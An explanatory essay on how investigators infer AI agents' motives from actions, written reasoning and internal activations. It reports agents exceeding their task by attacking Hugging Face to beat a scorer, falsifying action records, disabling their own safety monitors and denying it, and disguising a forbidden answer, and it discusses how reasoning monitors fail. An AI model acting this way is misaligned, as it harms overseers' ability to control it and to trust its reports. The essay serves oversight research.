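Investigators could easily have inferred the wrong motive from actions alone. An agent would have searched for private records of earlier attempts at the tasks whether it was looking for solutions or for clues about the scorer. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but even a complete list of them might have fitted either motive.

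The messages and written reasoning showed what the agents believed. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and many were confident of this, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They had also found a way to work out the answers they needed to submit, but they thought a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way.

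That belief was false. OpenAI's scoring included no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. Someone who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have seen no way for the attack to help them pass and might well have inferred a more sinister goal, such as gaining control of computers for its own sake.

The course of the attack provides some evidence of the agents' purpose, but it is weaker than it looks. One agent that had given out many assignments seemed to lose interest after other agents found nothing at Hugging Face that would help it get round the scoring. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. Activity also fell sharply on 12 July, when a large group of agents stopped at once, probably because something external ended their runs.

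The agents' actions were better evidence of whether they cared only about their own scores. Some agents carried out risky experiments even though their own runs would end before the results reached the others. An agent that wanted only to pass its own task would have had no reason to do this. Whether these agents were being generous is less clear. One described such an experiment as altruistic, while another wrote that it should obey the collective. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

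The agents' written reasoning also showed whether they thought they had permission. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this and found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent noted this, along with the fact that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, and decided to continue. The shutdown experiments suggested that clearer instructions could solve the problem, but these may not be enough for an agent that knows it is breaking the rules.

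### Who reads the transcripts?

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of such falsification, and the agents' reasoning linked them to fooling the scorer rather than people. But more skilful falsification would have been harder to find, and the search missed some cases that the investigators already knew about. They found no sign that agents had tried to falsify their written reasoning, so the record of actions was the less reliable of the two.

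Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given an innocent description to a malicious change to a Hugging Face project, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught any.

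Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI readers on transcripts that people had labelled. When the readers wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all cases of cheating on a test and about 80 per cent of cases in which an agent hid its abilities.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are hiding their abilities, and an AI reader flags 80% of those agents and 5% of the rest. It would flag 16 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980, so only about a quarter of the 65 flagged agents would be hiding their abilities. But the total still gives a good estimate of how common the behaviour is. If p is the true share of agents hiding their abilities, the reader should flag a share of 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.065 gives p = 0.02, or 20 agents in 1,000. Hall and Thompson therefore consider AI readers very useful for estimating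 how often agents misbehave, but not for catching nearly every case.

This correction works only if we know how often the reader makes mistakes, and nobody has measured that for the motives in the Hugging Face transcripts. A few wrong labels would barely affect the finding that 97 of 100 agents were interested in the scorer, but a reader that tended to confuse the two main motives could change the 60-to-30 split between them much more.

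The investigators also could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had locked away after the attack. METR had earlier argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models and search the training data for similar incidents. According to The Decoder, METR also wanted developers to test how removing parts of the training data changes the behaviour.

If investigators could rerun the model, they could truthfully tell some agents that nobody would check how they got their answers. Agents that were interested in Hugging Face only because of the scorer should then submit their answers and leave the site alone. One of the investigators wrote in a post archived by The Code that they had a pretty good overall understanding of the agents' reasoning on some important topics, but that such work would probably get harder.

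### Two disabled monitors

OpenAI could not establish the motive in two simpler cases from October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes both cases. On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. On 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra disabled its own monitor while reusing code from a different project, and later denied this to the programmer.

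OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and did not know whether the agents had been too persistent in carrying out their instructions or had a tendency to evade monitoring. If the alerts went out through the chat app, switching them off could have been either an excessively literal way to obey the instruction or a way to evade monitoring.

A controlled test could help distinguish these motives. The company could give an agent the same instruction when the chat app carries both security alerts and harmless notices, such as meeting reminders. An agent taking the instruction too literally should switch off both, while one trying to avoid monitoring would have reason to switch off only the alerts. Sending the alerts by email would provide another check, since the instruction would then give the agent no reason to interfere with them.

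The false denial in the other case makes concealment more likely but does not prove it. The agent may have left out the monitor by accident and wrongly assumed that the copied code still included it. Investigators could check whether agents leave out ordinary parts of a program as often as they leave out monitors, and whether they also give false answers about those parts. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off, but those cases are hard to interpret without knowing how often agents switch off other things.

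### How far to trust written reasoning

The agent's written reasoning from when it removed the monitor might not reveal its motive, because models do not always mention what influenced their answers. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The models often changed their answers to match the hint, but mentioned it in their reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Some people have interpreted this as deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often an honest model would mention a hint, since it is unclear how closely the written reasoning follows the process that produces the answer.

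Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which researchers monitored models' reasoning to prevent cheating, and the models apparently learned to keep their intentions out of it. If developers penalise a model for writing about shortcuts, it can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or not mentioning them. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 80 of them before such training, then takes 90 and mentions 30 afterwards. An overseer who only counted mentions would think shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had fallen by a tenth.

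An admission in written reasoning is usually better evidence than silence. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about cheating and about going beyond their task, and it is hard to see why they would have invented this. The investigators also found that agents rarely reasoned about hiding their actions from people. That finding is weaker because it depends on the agents having written down any such reasoning and on the AI reader having noticed it. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the main model, so outsiders can't easily judge whether training discouraged remarks about hiding actions.

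Written reasoning is especially useful for suggesting motives to test, since Powers's method and the scores for goal-directedness leave the investigator to come up with them. For example, the DeepMind researchers read reasoning in which Gemini expressed worry about finishing its task, then changed the instructions to test whether that worry explained its behaviour.

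## Does looking inside a system settle what its behaviour leaves open?

An agent's written reasoning can omit what produced its actions, so investigators might examine its activations instead. Looking inside Volkswagen's software showed that it could recognise a test, but people had written that software as steps that other programmers could follow. The inside of a neural network is harder to interpret because it is mostly unexplained numbers.

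### A chip with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much an investigator can learn from complete access alone. It studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

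Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using an arithmetic unit and small stores of data called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would produce the same explanation.

They first disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only one of the games happened to need, so a neuroscientist who concluded that one of them was specifically for Donkey Kong would be mistaken.

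The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five transistors given as examples had a direct role in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording think the activity and the brightness probably both varied with the stage of the game.

Another method looks for influence between regions of the chip by testing whether past activity in one helps predict activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but when the chip ran Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns, one followed the chip's clock and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it adds two numbers.

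The test was harsh in one respect, because the chip only started games. Jonas and Kording note that disabling transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. AI researchers can often come closer to this by choosing a model's inputs. But Jonas and Kording also say that the right structure would be fairly easy to test once someone had thought of it, so even with complete access they still had to guess, as Powers's tester does.

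Even with the engineers' account of the chip, an overseer would not know what a particular computer is doing. The same processor can run a game or a payroll program, depending on the instructions in memory. Similarly, a language model can pursue different goals with the same weights, depending on its prompt.

### Must a goal leave a trace inside?

There is a good argument that any system that pursues a goal must contain some information about it, because the system has to distinguish actions that lead to the goal from actions that don't. A digital thermostat stores its target temperature as a number. An agent that plans by simulating the results of its options needs some way to score those results. This information exists before the agent reaches its goal, so an overseer who could read it might be able to intervene in time.

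This seems right for agents that plan, but the information need not resemble a description of the outcome. The acoustic torpedo steered by sound and contained no representation of a ship, so an investigator who searched it for one might wrongly conclude that it was no danger to ships.

### What a probe can show

Researchers often look for information in a neural network using a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model that plays a board game keeps track of the pieces. They run it on many positions, record its activations and label each recording with the true position. They then train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest.

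A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Someone could have predicted a pixel's brightness from one of Jonas and Kording's transistors, even though the transistor did not control that brightness. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself. If a model's activations contained an exact copy of a maze, a large enough probe might learn to find the shortest route through it, even if the model never did.

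Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents. Information concerns what the state correlates with, and use concerns what it causes the system to do. Probes provide evidence about information, but researchers have to change the state to get evidence about use. Chalmers gives the example of a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. When researchers altered its activations so that a probe would report a white piece on a square that held a black one, the network made moves that suited a white piece.

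### The grid-world agent's map

Arghal and colleagues recorded the activations of their grid-world agent, GPT-OSS-20B, just before and just after its written reasoning. They trained a probe to identify what each grid square contained, such as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

Before the reasoning, the probe was right about roughly 70 per cent of squares. It usually found the goal but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal, as if the model represented only the goal's approximate position. The probe's best single guess was, on average, less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids. The probe was worse at finding walls.

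After the reasoning, the map was harder to recover, and the probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent. But the next move was easier to predict. A second probe, which predicted up to ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions, although the probe got the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time, but a fairer comparison would allow for routes that often repeat a direction. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations away from the layout of the grid and towards the next step.

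The decoded maps also suggest a different interpretation of the model's mistakes. If the model moves left when the goal is on the right, but its internal map places the goal on the left, it may be pursuing the correct goal with a wrong belief about where the goal is. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map, ranging from 37 per cent in mazes to 88 per cent on fairly open grids.

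This is the distinction between goals and beliefs that behaviour often fails to reveal. But the probe probably explains fewer than 57.9 per cent of the mistakes. Some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck, since on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Also, if the decoded map accurately recorded what the model believed, it should predict the model's moves better than the real grid does. Instead, about 87 per cent of all the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded map.

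This is probably because the researchers had trained the probe to reproduce the real grid, not the model's beliefs about it. When the probe puts the goal in the wrong place, the model may have the location wrong, or the probe may have misread the model. The decoded maps fitted the moves better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal. They interpret this as a sign that the model plans with a blurred map, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

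The team then tested whether the model used these activations by replacing some of them with activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once could change the move, but replacing all the activations for the grid's squares is close to showing the model a different grid. So it is still unclear whether the model relies on the map that the probe found.

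Even a perfect map would not show that the model's purpose was to reach the goal square, because a model whose purpose was to avoid that square would also need to represent the square's location.

### From information to desires

Chalmers describes beliefs and desires as propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes towards a proposition, such as that it is raining. Finding which concepts are active in a system is not enough to identify its beliefs or desires. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

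Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim, which would keep a running list of a system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers takes the idea partly from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from a complete physical description of him. Nobody has such a description of a person, but AI developers have something close to one for their models.

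Existing tools fall well short of providing a log of a system's thoughts. To train a probe, researchers need examples whose answers they already know. They can get these for the positions of pieces on a board, but for goals they would need systems whose goals they already knew. If they inferred those goals from behaviour, the probe would learn any mistakes in their inferences.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, do not need such a list of answers, so they might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. But Chalmers notes that they are better at finding concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, than whole propositions, and that it isn't clear whether they identify goals.

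### A classifier for goal-directedness

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of unknown goals by training systems in different ways and looking for differences inside them. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from two ways to generate a policy. One is to choose a policy at random. The other is to choose a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is then

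G = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random choice).

If both methods are equally common and a classifier gives an 80 per cent probability that a policy came from a reward function, G is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Rewards confined to a few states tend to require planning ahead, so a stricter version compares them with rewards spread over many states.

Xu and Rivera then tried something similar with language models. They trained copies of Llama 2 on maths problems, scoring some copies on every word or word fragment in each text and others on just one, chosen at random. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of copy apart from their activations. It also correctly ordered models trained on a different set of problems by how much of each text they had been scored on, including some scored on ten fragments.

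The classifier found some trace of the training method, but that trace may not be goal-directedness. A model scored on one fragment per text also gets much less feedback, so the classifier might be detecting how much training changed the model.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Two thermostats may both keep a room at 20 degrees, one using a bending metal strip and the other a microchip. A probe trained to recognise one mechanism could miss the other. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and could not use probes to tell which task a network had learned.

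That experiment is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, because Rajcic and Søgaard gave their probes only raw weights, while Xu and Rivera used activations. Weights are especially hard to compare because the same network can have its units arranged in many orders. But the general objection is a good reason not to assume that a probe trained on one model will work on another.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, so an investigator would find a representation of yellow inside it but none of cheese. That finding would be useful to an overseer, who could predict from it that the mouse would also run towards a bar of yellow soap.

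### Internal evidence in system cards

AI companies now use internal evidence to judge their own models' motives. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on the model's abilities and safety), describes how an earlier version of the model accidentally saw an answer it was not allowed to use. The model submitted the answer anyway, but stated a wider margin of error to make the answer look plausible. Internal features associated with strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at the time.

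Anthropic concluded from evidence of this kind that earlier versions knew they were being deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear. But Anthropic was "fairly confident" that they were using unwanted means to complete users' tasks rather than pursuing hidden goals. Features for concealment could be active in either case, so their activity was evidence that the deception was deliberate, but not of its ultimate purpose.

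The same feature can also have opposite effects at different strengths. *White-Box Interpretability*, which summarises another part of the card, reports that features associated with wrongdoing promoted a forbidden action when they were moderately strong, but led the model to refuse when they were very strong. Anthropic calls this a "dual role". An overseer who noticed such a feature would have to vary its strength to find out whether it was promoting the action or the refusal.

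*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a language model's activations into sentences. One AI model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked these cases by other methods.

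Anthropic tried to distinguish whether Claude Mythos 5.2 believed it was being tested from whether it used that belief. An AI judge scored test records from 1 to 10, giving 6 or more only if internal evidence connected the belief to a concrete choice. Of these records, 43 per cent scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a judge can connect a belief to a choice that the model would have made anyway.

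Better evidence about beliefs would have helped researchers interpret an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model in simulated versions of the test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A reliable probe could help show whether the model believed its targets were simulated or was only making an excuse. But to train one, researchers would first need cases in which they were sure what the model believed.

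### Direction from outside

Babcock and McShea argue that investigators who study only a system's mechanism will miss what directs it. They cite flatworms that regrow after researchers cut off their heads and tails. If the researchers also alter the electrical state of the remaining piece, it can grow a head at each end and will do so again after later cuts, even though its genes have not changed. An investigator who looked for the cause in the genes would not find it. But the electrical pattern is still inside the worm, so the example shows the risk of looking in the wrong place more than it counts against looking inside.

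Their caribou example shows this more clearly. The herds are often moving away from mosquitoes when they seem to be following the seasons. A complete description of a caribou's brain might show that it avoids being bitten, but an observer also needs to know where the mosquitoes are to predict where the herd will go. The same is true of AI agents that take directions from one another. An investigator who had the weights of the models that attacked Hugging Face, but not the messages the agents exchanged, would have missed much of what directed the attack.

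### Which ambiguities remain?

Internal evidence is most useful when two possible goals depend on different signals. The cruise control's tester had to change gears and tyres to find out whether it was controlling engine speed, wheel speed or road speed. A mechanic could have found out by following the wire from the controller to the wheel sensor. In a neural network, researchers have to find the equivalent of that wire by experiment, but if they succeed, they can rule out goals that would have taken many behavioural tests to tell apart.

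Looking inside is less decisive for Mindermann and Armstrong's chess player, who may want to win, or may want to lose but be systematically wrong about how to do it. Suppose the player is a program that scores each position and chooses the move with the highest score. A second program gives every position the opposite score and chooses the move with the lowest. The two programs play identically, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart.

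The code does not show that the second program's purpose is to lose. Its scores could measure how good a position is for losing, in which case the program is very bad at achieving its purpose, or they could measure danger, in which case it is good at avoiding danger. The ambiguity is now about what the scores mean rather than what the moves are for. The code is still useful, because it shows that the program would start to play badly if a programmer changed it to choose the highest score.

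Opening the cabinet that keeps its air at 37 degrees would not reveal whether it was for hatching eggs or growing bacteria. An engineer could trace every wire from the thermometer to the heater and explain how the cabinet holds its temperature, but would still have to find out who bought it and why.
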